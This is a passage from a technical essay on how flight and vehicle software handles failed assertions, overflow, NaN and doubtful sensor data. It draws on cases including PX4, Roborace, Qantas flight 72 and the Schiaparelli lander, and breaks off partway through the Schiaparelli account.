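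On 31 January 2026, the developer celskeggs proposed a setting that makes the framework end the program after any failed assertion, even if the hook returns (pull request 4677, *Add option to force assertions to always abort*). NASA has since added the setting to F Prime as `FW_ASSERTIONS_ALWAYS_ABORT`, which is off by default. The forced abort comes after the hook has run, so a flight system can still send its FATAL event.

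### Forcing an abort or leaving the choice to the mission

The safety argument for forcing an abort when an assertion fails is that the code after it relies on the condition being true. A programmer who has asserted `motor < 4` does not write a second test for motor 7. If execution continues, the program runs the operation the assertion was meant to guard.

The pull request's main argument is performance. If a failed assertion might return, the compiler has to generate code for what happens next. This extra code can keep the compiler from inlining short functions (copying them into the places that use them), so the program becomes larger and slower. Registering a hook that always stops the program does not solve this, because the compiler often cannot determine which hook the program will use. NASA developers add in a code comment that assertions which can return interfere with static analysis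 (checking for bugs without running the program), because the tool has to consider paths on which the asserted condition is false.

However, celskeggs acknowledged that some projects need to turn off aborting while the software runs, and kept the old behaviour as the default for them. JPL's 1995 guide supports this choice for spacecraft. Where applicable, it calls for two ways to enable or disable each fault response, one through the stored command sequence and the other through ground control or the fault-protection software. An abort setting fixed at build time allows neither, so the same rule applies during a quiet cruise and during landing.

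Still, leaving the decision to the mission gives less freedom than it seems to. The FATAL handler can end the program, suspend the thread or let it continue, but it cannot skip the faulty line. To continue safely, the programmer has to write a way out next to the check, for example by returning from `setMotor` without sending a command:

```cpp
if (motor >= 4) {
    reportEvent(INVALID_MOTOR, motor);
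    return;                // leave all the motor commands unchanged
}
```

A project can reasonably force the abort if it has a backup ready. If it has to keep a function running through a landing, it would do better to leave the setting off and write such exits into the code for that phase. Leaving the setting off without writing the exits is the worst combination, because the software detects the corruption and then spreads it.

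### The dispute over switching checks off after testing

In 1973, the computer scientist Tony Hoare argued against removing checks. He thought it absurd to run them during debugging, when nobody relies on the results, and then remove them in production, when a wrong result could be disastrous. He compared this to a sailor who wears a life jacket while training on dry land and takes it off at sea.

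Assertions can fail even after the code has been debugged, although developers who remove them sometimes argue that they are only notes about what must be true and can no longer fail. A cosmic ray can flip a bit even in a program with no bugs, and large programs almost always have some. Holzmann estimates that even a great development process leaves 0.1 to 1 defects per thousand lines after testing, or 100 to 1,000 defects in a million lines.

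Processing time is a better argument for removing checks. Ariane 5's engineers left three conversions unprotected to limit the computer's workload, and that decision contributed to the loss of the rocket. But some checks take much longer than others. Suppose a processor runs at 200 million cycles per second and repeats its control calculation every 2.5 milliseconds. If it performs 2,000 simple assertions per calculation at 10 cycles each, they take 0.1 milliseconds, or 4% of the time available. A single assertion that inspects every entry in a table of 10,000 could take as long as all the others combined. If the processor is short of time, engineers can remove that assertion, or run it less often, and keep the rest.

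Removing assertions can also change what the program does. If a programmer puts the instruction to send a message inside an assertion that checks whether it was sent, deleting the assertion also deletes the instruction. An old F Prime setting removed assertions completely, but the current one evaluates the condition and ignores the result. The program still gains some speed, because the compiler can usually drop a simple comparison that has no other effect. NASA warns developers to use the setting with caution because many of these checks guard against serious errors, such as accessing memory outside a list.

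False alarms are the strongest reason to switch a check off. Programmers make mistakes in assertions as they do in other code, so each assertion might stop a healthy vehicle. At Curiosity's density, a million lines contain 22,600 assertions. If one in 10,000 of them were wrong in a way that only flight conditions revealed, about two could raise false alarms in flight. JPL's study of earlier missions had found that even standard fault protection can have side effects that cause a mission to fail. Hoare's comparison of checks to life jackets fits only when the response to an alarm is fairly safe, because an assertion that halts the only computer can bring down the vehicle.

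Experiments have not settled the dispute. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006) studied two commercial software components at Microsoft and found that files with more assertions per line had significantly fewer faults per line. JPL gave evidence of this kind as a reason for its density rule. But the assertions may not have caused the difference. Careful programmers may write more assertions and also make fewer mistakes, and files that a team understands well may be easier both to check and to get right. Even if the assertions did reduce faults, they may have done so by exposing them during development. The study therefore supports writing assertions but provides little evidence on whether to leave them on in flight.

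### Comparing a check with its response

Invented numbers show how the answer depends on the response. Suppose that half of all alarms from a certain assertion are real, and that a real error destroys the vehicle one time in five if nothing reacts to it. With the check off, 1,000 situations that would have set off the alarm include 500 real errors, and 100 vehicles are lost. With the check on, the losses depend on what happens after an alarm:

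| Phase and response | Chance that the response loses the vehicle | Vehicles lost per 1,000 alarms, check on | Check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: enter safe mode | 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| Landing: halt, with no backup | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Landing: hand over to a backup | 5% | 50 | 100 |
| Landing: record the error and run on | No added risk | 100 | 100 |

If processing time allows, an engineer worried about false alarms during landing should keep the check on and have the software record the error and continue. This loses no more vehicles than switching the check off, and the record helps engineers see what went wrong. Switching the check off is still clearly better than halting without a backup.

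The table treats all alarms from the assertion alike, but the share that are real differs from check to check. An invalid motor number is nearly always a real error, while an assertion about a sensor reading may fail mostly in unusual weather. JPL requires independent detections to agree before the spacecraft makes a severe response that a faulty sensor could trigger by mistake. A single assertion cannot meet that requirement, which is another reason to handle doubtful sensor readings in ordinary code.

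## Choosing what a failed calculation returns

The routine `setMotor` can return without sending a command when the motor number is invalid. But most calculations must return a number, because the next line of code uses it. If the true result does not fit in memory or does not exist, the calculation has to return a replacement.

### Four ways to store 40,000

The number 40,000 is too large for a signed 16-bit integer. If a program tries to store it in one, there are four common outcomes:

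- Trap: the computer raises an exception and stores nothing.
- Wrap-around: the computer keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which represent 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.
- Saturation: the computer stores the nearest value that fits, 32,767.
- Flagged substitute: the program stores another value, such as the previous one, and sets a flag to mark it as doubtful.

A trap without a handler ends the program, whatever the number represents. The other three outcomes can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the quantity. Suppose the delivery drone stores a thrust command, a heading and a height as signed 16-bit integers. A thrust of 32,767 is full power, and the motor controllers treat negative values as zero. The heading divides a full circle into 65,536 steps, and the height is in centimetres.

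| Stored result | Thrust command | Heading | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25,536 (wrap-around) | Motors off | −140.3°, the same direction as the correct 219.7° | 255 metres below ground |
| 32,767 (saturation) | Full thrust | 180°, wrong by 39.7° | 328 metres above ground |
| Previous value, with a flag | Slightly out of date | Slightly out of date | Good for a few seconds of hovering |

Saturation suits the thrust command, because the motors could not have delivered more than full thrust. Wrap-around suits headings and sums that go out of range partway through but end within it. For example, 30,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 wraps to −25,536 after the first step and back to the correct 20,000 after the second. Saturation would give 32,767 − 20,000 = 12,767.

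Both numbers are dangerous as heights because later code would treat them as measurements. Returning the previous height is better, as long as the software that uses it also checks the flag.

### What Ada, C and Rust do by default

Ada, a language common in aerospace, checks whether a value is in range and raises an exception called `Constraint_Error` if it isn't. Programmers can turn these checks off to make a program run faster, but then the language no longer guarantees any particular result when a value is out of range.

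The C standard lets each compiler define the result of storing 40,000 in a signed 16-bit integer, and common compilers wrap it to −25,536 without a run-time warning. When signed arithmetic overflows, the standard doesn't define the result at all, so a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and delete a programmer's check for it. Converting a floating-point number to an integer type too small to hold it is also undefined.

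In Rust, the result of an out-of-range conversion depends on how the programmer writes it. When converting to a signed 16-bit integer, `as` turns the integer 40,000 into −25,536 but the floating-point number 40,000.0 into 32,767. For integers, `try_from` returns either a valid integer or an error that the program has to handle. If an addition overflows, Rust by default stops the current thread in debug builds and wraps around in release builds. As with F Prime's standard assertions, testing only the debug build doesn't show how the release build will behave in flight.

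Projects can avoid depending on these defaults by naming the behaviour they want at each conversion, or by proving that the value always fits.

### Default results in IEEE 754

Floating-point numbers store a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The usual 64-bit format holds values up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so overflow is rare, but a program can still divide by zero or take the square root of a negative number. Nearly all general-purpose processors handle these cases according to IEEE 754, a standard from 1985.

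The IEEE 754 floating-point standard uses "exception" for the event itself and "trap" for a jump to a handler. By default, the processor does not trap. It raises a status flag, supplies a default result and continues with the next instruction. *How Java's Floating-Point Hurts Everyone Everywhere* (Kahan and Darcy, 1998) lists the defaults and judges which exceptions a program can ignore. Kahan was one of the standard's main designers.

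| Exception | Example | Default result | Can a program ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | 0 ÷ 0, √−3, ∞ − ∞ | NaN ("not a number") | Rarely for long |
| Overflow | 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ | Usually ∞ or −∞ | Rarely for long |
| Division by zero | 3 ÷ 0 | ∞ or −∞ | Almost always |
| Underflow | 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰ | Zero or a very tiny number | Usually |
| Inexact result | 1 ÷ 3 | The rounded result | Almost always |

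The last three judgements assume that no invalid operation or overflow has occurred.

Returning infinity often gives the right result without special code. Suppose the drone estimates the time until it reaches the ground by dividing its height by its speed of descent, and brakes if the result is less than 3 seconds. When it hovers at 40 metres, 40 ÷ 0 returns infinity, which is not less than 3, so the drone correctly does not brake.

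However, floating-point arithmetic has a positive and a negative zero. If the software calculates the speed of descent by multiplying an upward speed of 0 by −1, it gets −0. The estimate is then negative infinity, which is less than 3, and the drone brakes unnecessarily.

Most arithmetic with NaN returns NaN, so NaN + 1 is NaN. Ordinary comparisons with NaN, such as "less than" and "equal to", are all false except "not equal", which is true even when a program compares NaN with itself.

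### Kahan's argument for continuing

Kahan argues that no single response to an exception suits every program. If all exceptions trapped, programmers would have to test the inputs of each risky operation or write a handler for each trap. Both approaches add many branches that rarely run, and mistakes in those branches can cause a loss of control. If every operation returns a value, the program can continue on its normal path and check for exceptions at a convenient point, when it may have more information.

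Kahan (1997), in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, describes a program that solves an equation by trial and error. The equation includes an inverse sine, which is defined only for inputs from −1 to 1. If the program guesses 1.3, a trap ends the search. If the calculation returns NaN instead, the program can move its next guess back towards the last one that worked.

The argument depends on the flags, because infinities and NaNs can disappear in later calculations. If an intermediate result overflows to infinity and the program then divides 5 by it, the answer is an ordinary-looking 0. The overflow flag stays raised until the program clears it, so a later check can still detect the overflow. Kahan and Darcy called Java's floating-point arithmetic dangerous because Java adopted the default results without the flags or the traps.

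A controller cannot postpone the check for long, because it sends a command in every cycle. A convenient point is just before the command leaves:

```cpp
std::feclearexcept(FE_ALL_EXCEPT);           // lower all the flags
F32 thrust = computeThrust(height, speed);
if (std::fetestexcept(FE_INVALID | FE_OVERFLOW)
        || !std::isfinite(thrust)) {         // NaN or infinity
    reportEvent(BAD_THRUST);
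    thrust = lastThrust;
}
```

The code needs to check both the flags and the result. The flags show that an infinity occurred, even if it has since turned into an ordinary number. But a NaN that arrives from outside, for example in a sensor message, raises no flag in ordinary arithmetic, so the code has to look for it in the result.

Compilers can break the first test by moving a calculation across the instruction that reads the flags. Kahan complained about this in 1997, and programmers still have to check that their compiler preserves the order. Hauser (1996) argued that the easiest short-term improvement was to fully support the standard's required features, including access to the flags from high-level languages. C added standard functions for accessing the flags in 1999.

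Kahan and Darcy use Ariane 5 as a warning against traps: "A trap too often catches creatures it was not set to catch." They blame Ada for ignoring the IEEE defaults, under which the guidance programs would have ignored the bad number. But Ada would have allowed a handler for the error, and the specification called for the shutdown. The defaults would also have given little protection if the guidance programs had used the number, because a 16-bit integer has no code for NaN. The programs would have received a wrong but valid integer.

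*Exceptions in IEEE 754 Arithmetic*, a 1990 newsgroup post, also defends the defaults, arguing that many real-time systems have no unexpected exceptions and so have no use for mandatory traps on them. That is true of a system whose designers have found every possible exception, but Ariane's designers wrongly thought they had.

### Choosing the substitute in advance

Kahan also proposed presubstitution, in which the program chooses a replacement value before the exception occurs. For example, sin(xy) ÷ x is undefined at x = 0, where it becomes 0 ÷ 0, but it approaches y as x approaches 0. If y is 3, the result at x = 0.001 is 2.9999955. A program that presubstitutes y for 0 ÷ 0 gets 3 at x = 0, which fits the neighbouring results. The default, NaN, would have spoiled later calculations that used it.

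This works well when the missing value can be derived mathematically, but it helps less with a lost sensor reading, because no formula gives the true height. It also acts only when an exception occurs. Kahan's counterexample is (sin x − sin y) ÷ (x − y), which rounding makes very inaccurate when x and y are almost equal. Replacing the result where they are exactly equal does not correct the inaccurate results where they are almost equal, so the programmer has to rewrite the formula.

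Kahan wanted programs to keep a record of exceptions as well. Organizing the record by where in the program each exception occurred, instead of by time, would keep an error that repeats a hundred times a second from filling the disk. A flight computer with little storage could do the same.

### How NaN gets past a range limiter

Many controllers pass their commands through a limiter, which should keep them within a safe range. Programmers often write it like this:

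```cpp
if (x > high)      x = high;
else if (x < low)  x = low;
```

If x is infinity, the first line replaces it with the upper limit. If x is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the NaN passes through unchanged.

Johnson (2014), in *NaN and analog records*, examined a limiter of this kind in EPICS, control software for large scientific instruments. The the software applied the limiter only if the upper limit was greater than the lower one. If either limit was NaN, this check failed and the software skipped the limiter, so even a command with an ordinary numeric value, such as a million, would have passed. Benjamin Franksen, an EPICS user, had asked about the problem because undetected NaNs had caused motors to start moving when they should not have. EPICS did mark the NaN as invalid afterwards, which can trigger an alarm and a preset response.

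Programmers can catch NaN by asking whether the value is inside the range:

```cpp
if (!(x >= low && x <= high)) {
    // x is too low, too high or NaN
}
```

This looks equivalent to the first version, and some compilers treat it that way. Popular compilers have a fast-arithmetic option that lets them assume NaN never occurs. When it is on, they may remove even an explicit test for NaN.

A limiter can also turn NaN into a valid but dangerous command. In a command to the PX4 autopilot, NaN for a quantity means that the autopilot should not control it. In the forum thread *Platform-Specific PX4 Bug*, jmltt describes sending acceleration commands to a drone with NaN for the vertical speed. The limiter left the NaN unchanged in a laptop simulator, but the same source code on the drone's VOXL2 computer replaced it with the maximum descent speed.

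An engineer at ModalAI, which makes the computer, reproduced the fault and used an AI coding tool to trace it. The compiler had translated part of the limiter into a single instruction that returns the smaller of two numbers. Given NaN and a limit, that instruction returns the limit. In PX4, downward speed is positive, so the upper limit meant a fast descent. The engineer solved this by adding an explicit test for NaN. The simulator could not have revealed the fault, because it ran on a different kind of processor.

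Some control software also checks values just before sending them to the hardware. For example, software from Quanser, a maker of laboratory control equipment, has a dedicated error code for attempts to write NaN to an analogue output.

### ArduPilot's different rules for simulation and flight

ArduPilot treats a numerical error as fatal in its simulator but tries to continue in flight. The simulator's `FLOAT_EXCEPT` setting, which the 2024 source file *SITL.cpp* turns on by default, makes a numerical error end the simulation with a floating-point exception. Stopping loses only a simulated flight, and it shows the developer where the error began.

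On a real vehicle, ArduPilot's limiter checks for NaN and records an internal error called "constraining nan". Recent versions then return the midpoint of the permitted range. If steering ranges from −45 to 45 degrees, the midpoint is straight ahead. If throttle ranges from 0 to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, which would make a drone hover if its full thrust is twice its weight, but would drive a parked rover forward. A programmer who knows what the value controls could choose a better substitute, but the midpoint at least avoids full steering lock and full throttle.

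The record is useful only if someone follows it up. In the forum thread *Internal Error Code 0x1000400 Rover 4.1.5*, the owner of a ground vehicle reports this error together with a reset of the motion sensor. Another user replies that it always appears after compass calibration and that they have never looked into it. The owner eventually traces the errors to a low supply voltage, a hardware problem that could have affected much more than one calculation. ArduPilot does make such errors hard to overlook by reporting them as a failed check before the next take-off, as the forum thread *PreArm* shows.

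Under the mixed policy, the simulator normally stops before the substitute has any effect, so developers who never turn `FLOAT_EXCEPT` off will not see how the vehicle behaves with a midpoint command. They need some runs with the setting on to find errors, and others with it off to test the vehicle's response.

### The Roborace crash

In October 2020, a car from the SIT Acronis Autonomous team in Roborace, a competition for self-driving cars, turned right at the start of a lap and drove into a concrete wall. A team engineer explained the crash in comments on Reddit. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, and Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (2020) both rely on those comments, so they are not independent sources.

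According to the engineer, the fault occurred earlier, while a human was driving the car to the start line. A short spike in the controller's inputs apparently turned the steering signal into NaN, and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car was cleared to drive itself, it accelerated normally with its wheels still turned to the right.

The team had written checks for failures that seemed more likely, but had not expected a NaN there. Stumpf reports that the existing validation covered only valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the team's monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators normally looked only at the summary indicators for failures, which were all green.

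The comments do not explain how NaN became full lock. A limiter or a conversion to an integer might have turned it into an extreme value, as PX4's limiter did. A test for NaN at the start line might not have prevented the crash. Engadget quotes the engineer as saying that the controller was trying to steer left by then, but the car did not respond. If so, the command was a valid number again, and only comparing it with the actual position of the wheels would have revealed the fault. The car was standing still, so keeping it there would have been safe.

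### Failure-oblivious computing

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues at MIT tested a more radical way to keep programs running in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004). They built a C compiler that adds code to let a program continue after it tries to use memory outside a list or other block of data. The added code discards any value the program tries to write there and supplies a made-up value when it tries to read.

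The compiler can in principle invent any value, but some values can trap the program in an endless loop. For example, the file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of a list for a "/" character. If the invented values never included that character, the search would never end. The compiler therefore supplies all the small integers in turn, with extra zeros and ones because programs read those most often.

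The team tested five programs with known memory errors: the mail readers Pine and Mutt, the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail, and Midnight Commander. They compiled each in three ways. The ordinary versions corrupted their own memory when the error occurred, and most then crashed. The versions that stopped at the first memory error were often useless, because the error occurred as soon as the program started. Sendmail, for instance, made a harmless memory error every time it checked for messages. All five failure-oblivious versions continued to work.

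Mutt, for example, reserved twice the length of a folder's name for a converted copy, although the copy could be 7/3 as long. A 30-byte name might therefore need 70 bytes when only 60 were available. The failure-oblivious version discarded the last 10 bytes and requested a folder with the shortened name from the mail server, which replied that no such folder existed. Mutt already had code to handle that reply, so it reported the problem and continued.

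Like Gray's paired processes, Apache could already replace a process that stopped, but doing so took time. When the team flooded both versions with requests that triggered the error, the failure-oblivious version served 5.7 times as many ordinary requests as the version that stopped. The team also ran its project's website on the failure-oblivious version for nine months, with about 400 outside requests a day, and noticed nothing unusual.

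The added checks usually slow a program by less than a factor of two, but some programs ran 8 to 12 times slower in earlier experiments with similar compilers. People reading email did not notice the delay. A controller that needs 1 millisecond of computation every 2.5 milliseconds could take twice as long and still meet its deadlines, but it would miss every deadline if it took eight times as long.

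### What happens in a controller that remembers

Rinard and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the fact that errors in servers don't propagate far. A server handles one request, sends the reply and starts the next, so a wrong value in one request rarely affects another. The researchers expected the method to work less well for numerical programs, where one error can spread through much of the calculation.

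Rinard's later overview, *Survival Techniques for Computer Programs*, repeats this doubt, but also suggests that continuing may be especially valuable in real-time programs that control something unstable, because stopping them usually leads to disaster. Both points apply to a drone's flight controller, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on where the error occurs.

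Suppose the drone corrects its height 100 times a second. It measures its error, which is how many metres it is below its target, and keeps a running sum of that error over time, in metre-seconds. Its thrust, as a percentage of full power, is 10 times the current error plus 2 times the running sum. While it hovers at its target height, the error is 0 and the sum is 25, which gives the 50% thrust it needs.

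If one height reading is 0 instead of 40 metres, the controller sets the thrust to full for a hundredth of a second. The running sum grows by 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, which adds 0.8 percentage points of thrust. The drone then rises a little, the error becomes negative, and the sum returns to 25. For example, being 10 centimetres too high for 4 seconds removes the extra 0.4.

If the running sum itself becomes 0, the thrust drops from 50% to 0%. The sum has to climb back to 25 before the drone can hover at its target again, which would take 5 seconds if the drone stayed 5 metres too low. The drone would probably survive this if it started at 40 metres, but it would hit the ground if it started at 3 metres.

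If one height reading is NaN, the running sum becomes NaN and stays NaN, even though all the later readings are correct. The controller cannot recover until something resets the sum. Substituting zero for the failed reading would have been much safer here than returning NaN, the IEEE default, although a NaN is easier to detect.

The two finite mistakes fade only because the drone keeps measuring its height. A navigation program that adds up accelerations to find a vehicle's speed has no such correction. One false reading of 100 metres per second squared, lasting a hundredth of a second, leaves the calculated speed wrong by 1 metre per second. After a minute, the calculated position is wrong by 60 metres, and the error keeps growing until another sensor, such as satellite navigation, corrects it.

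So short error propagation can hold for a controller, but only if fresh measurements correct its stored values and no NaN gets into them. The programmer can protect the running sum by checking each new value before storing it:

```cpp
F32 next = heightSum + heightError * dt;
if (!std::isfinite(next)) {
    reportEvent(BAD_HEIGHT_ERROR);
    next = heightSum;                        // keep the last good sum
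}
heightSum = std::clamp(next, minSum, maxSum);
```

Saturation helps in the last line. Without it, a drone held down, perhaps by a parcel caught on a branch, would build up an enormous sum and shoot upwards when freed.

### Later work and criticism

Rinard's overview also describes methods for other kinds of errors, including a limit on how often a loop can repeat. The most promising for a vehicle is data-structure repair, which replaces bad data according to rules that the data should satisfy. In one test, a processor emulator miscounted the size of its store of translated code and eventually stopped on a failed assertion. With repair, the software recalculated the size from the items in the store, which is much safer than inventing a value, and the emulator finished its work.

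*Automatic Runtime Error Repair and Containment via Recovery Shepherding* (Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard, 2014) applied the idea to division by zero, for which the system returned zero, and to attempts to use a memory address that points to nothing. The program continued acceptably after 17 of 18 errors from widely used desktop and server programs. The system tracked all data that depended on an invented value, and in 13 cases that data eventually disappeared from the program.

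Both studies tested known errors in programs that do not control machinery, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work in vehicles. The original team also warned that developers may become less careful if they expect the computer to hide their mistakes. The team suggested banning the method during development, much as ArduPilot's simulator stops after a numerical error.

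Rinard and colleagues were too optimistic in suggesting that administrators might safely ignore security updates for memory errors. Mutt's shortened folder name happened to match no existing folder. If it had matched one, the user would have opened the wrong mailbox without warning.

The 2014 system reduces this danger by keeping affected data inside the program until that data has disappeared. A word processor can wait before it saves a file, but a flight controller has to send the motors a new command within a few milliseconds, even if the command depends on affected data.

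## Passing doubtful data between subsystems

Whether a substitute value is safe depends partly on what information the rest of the software receives about it. If the drone's rangefinder module repeats the last height after a lost echo, and the landing routine receives only the number 40, the routine cannot treat an old height differently from a fresh one. On Ariane 5, the main computer steered using diagnostic data that it interpreted as flight data.

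### What to send with each value

With each number, a sending unit should say whether the value is valid, when the sensor measured it, what range the sensor can cover and which sensor it came from. For the drone's height, a programmer could put all of this in one structure:

```cpp
struct Height {
    I32    cm;             // the value itself
    Status status;         // MEASURED, HELD, ESTIMATED or INVALID
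    U32    measuredAtMs;   // when the sensor took the reading
    I32    minCm, maxCm;   // the limits of what the sensor can measure
    Source source;         // LASER_1, LASER_2 or BAROMETER
};
```

The timestamp has to record when the height was measured. If the module stamps each repeated height with the current time, a ten-second-old reading looks new. The sensor's limits matter because a reading at the edge of its range may stand for anything beyond it. A rangefinder that measures up to 50 metres and reports 50 could be 50 metres up or 90. Knowing the source lets a receiver notice that two heights from different modules come from the same laser and so don't confirm each other.

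NaN can mark a number as invalid, but it says nothing about age or cause.

### The status bits of ARINC 429

Aircraft designers have sent a status with each value for decades. ARINC 429 is an aviation industry standard for passing data between electronic units. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas flight 72, describes its 32-bit message, called a word:

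| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 8 | Identifies the quantity, such as altitude |
| Source/destination identifier | 2 | Names the sender or the intended receiver |
| Data | 19 | Holds the value |
| Sign/status matrix | 2 | Gives the status of the value |
| Parity | 1 | Makes the number of ones odd, so that a receiver can detect a flipped bit |

The two bits of the sign/status matrix can indicate normal operation, no computed data, a functional test or a failure warning. A receiver should use the value for control only when the bits indicate normal operation. It has to read the label first, because for some types of data the same bits indicate "minus" or "south", according to Curtiss-Wright's *ARINC 429* (2023).

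None of the five fields holds a timestamp, so the receiver has to judge the data's age by when words arrive. No status code exists for a held or estimated value, so a unit must either send its last good reading marked as normal or withhold it. Most seriously, a status code can report only the faults that the sending unit has detected.

### Substitute values in PROFIsafe

Industrial controllers often replace doubtful data with values that engineers chose in advance. The PROFIsafe protocol carries safety-related data over the same network as ordinary data. Its publisher, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, promises that any communication fault will lead to a defined safety reaction.

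SEW-Eurodrive's *Process input data (F-PI) substitute values* describes a safety device for motor drives that replaces all the process data it sends with 0. This works if engineers define each signal so that 0 is the cautious value. If 1 means "the guard is closed", a substitute of 0 stops the machine as if the guard were open. A height has no such cautious value. If the drone received a substitute height of 0 centimetres, its landing routine would switch off the motors in mid-air.

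The error-state bit in SEW-Eurodrive's device is an exception. It becomes 1 to mark the zeros as substitutes. But if the protocol itself is faulty, this bit also becomes 0, so the receiver has to check the state of the connection before relying on it.

PROFIsafe equipment also has rules for returning to real data. According to an ABB manual, a motor drive's safety module goes passive and cuts the motor's torque after a checksum error or a timeout. Before the module can resume, both error flags must be clear and the controller must have stopped commanding substitute values. This wait is acceptable for a stationary machine, but a vehicle in flight needs a usable value in the meantime.

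### Reject, hold, estimate or vote

A receiver can reject a doubtful value and do without it. The drone can do without the battery figure on the customer's phone, but if it rejects a height reading, it needs a substitute.

Holding the last good value is the simplest choice. In the earlier descent at 2 metres per second, a height held for half a second would be 1 metre too high. The error can be as large as the value's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the holding time. If the drone can descend at 4 metres per second and the landing routine tolerates an error of 1 metre, the software may hold a height for at most a quarter of a second.

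The software can reduce the error by estimating how much the height has changed since the last valid reading. If that reading was 40 metres and the descent speed was 2 metres per second, the estimate after half a second is 39 metres. If the descent is also accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the true height is 38.875 metres, so the estimate is wrong by 12.5 centimetres and the held value of 40 metres is wrong by 112.5 centimetres. However, the speed needs to come from another source, because if it is calculated from the same rangefinder, losing the echo makes both the height and the speed unreliable.

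With three sensors, the receiver can take the middle value. Suppose the drone has two lasers and a barometer, and its true height is about 40 metres:

| Situation | Laser 1 | Laser 2 | Barometer | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 40.1 | 39.9 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| One bad sensor | 0.0 | 39.9 | 40.3 | 26.7 | 39.9 |
| Two bad sensors that agree | 12.0 | 12.1 | 40.3 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
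| Two bad sensors, one low and one high | 0.0 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 40.3 |

Unlike averaging, taking the middle value protects against a single bad sensor, however wrong it is. But if two sensors agree on a wrong value, that value becomes the middle one. The two lasers might do this in fog that reflects both beams 12 metres below the drone. If the software also rejects any sensor that differs from the middle value, it will then reject the barometer, the only correct sensor.

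Airbus encountered this problem on a test flight of an A340 in December 1991. Two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong, and the flight control software rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the logic for the A340 and its sister aircraft, the A330, but the new version contained the flaw that led to passenger injuries on Qantas flight 72.

### Qantas flight 72

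The sensors on the A340 test flight measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the A330's flight control computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle. Three air data inertial reference units supply each computer with this angle and other flight data.

For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values. They treated angle of attack differently, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used all three only to detect a bad reading.

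If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor strayed for more than 1 second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use an old angle while manoeuvring, so the software had to take a new value before starting another hold. It took that value without comparing the sensors or limiting how fast the angle could change.

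On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes. Airbus later reproduced the first dive in a simulation:

| Time from first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Before 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
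| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present when the hold ended. The average jumped to 26 degrees, and two protective functions together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet. This dive and a weaker second one injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

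The computer in charge detected a mismatch between its two channels during the first dive and gave up control of the elevators. The other computers ran the same logic, and a second dive followed less than three minutes later.

The spike's size suggests its cause. In binary, 37,000 is 32,768 + 4,096 + 128 + 8. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude stands for 45 degrees in an angle of attack, and the bit for 4,096 feet stands for 5.625 degrees. Together they make 50.625 degrees, which matches the flight recorder because it did not store the two smaller bits for this angle. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The unit sent these words with the status "normal operation", and the parity check could not detect the error because the unit calculated the parity bit after it had assembled the word.

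Comparing the reading with the other two sensors at 1.2 seconds would have caught the second spike. The computer could not safely hold the old angle any longer, but it could have taken a new one from sensors 2 and 3, which were both working. The ATSB also mentions limits on the range and rate of change of each input, and a comparison between angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch.

The logic filtered out almost all the spikes on this flight, and the ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Airbus had considered single spikes and steadily drifting values, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Its new software no longer holds the old angle for 1.2 seconds. It monitors each sensor for inconsistency and oscillation, and rejects a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem.

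The faulty unit also gave a warning that the computers did not use. It marked almost all its inertial data (attitude, acceleration and similar quantities) as invalid, while still marking its air data as valid. A single processor prepared both kinds of data, so a failure in one was good reason to doubt the other. A week after the accident, Airbus told pilots that if a unit reported an inertial fault, they should manually switch off its air data as well as its inertial data.

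### The Schiaparelli lander

On Qantas flight 72, the sending unit failed to flag bad data. On the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, the sensor flagged its data, but the software mishandled it.

Schiaparelli entered the atmosphere of Mars on 19 October 2016 and opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound. The lander then swung so fast that its rotation rate exceeded the maximum its sensor could measure, and the sensor set a saturation flag. According to *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the agency's published version of the inquiry board's report, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at that maximum rate while the flag was set. It added up this rate over time to work out which way the lander was pointing.

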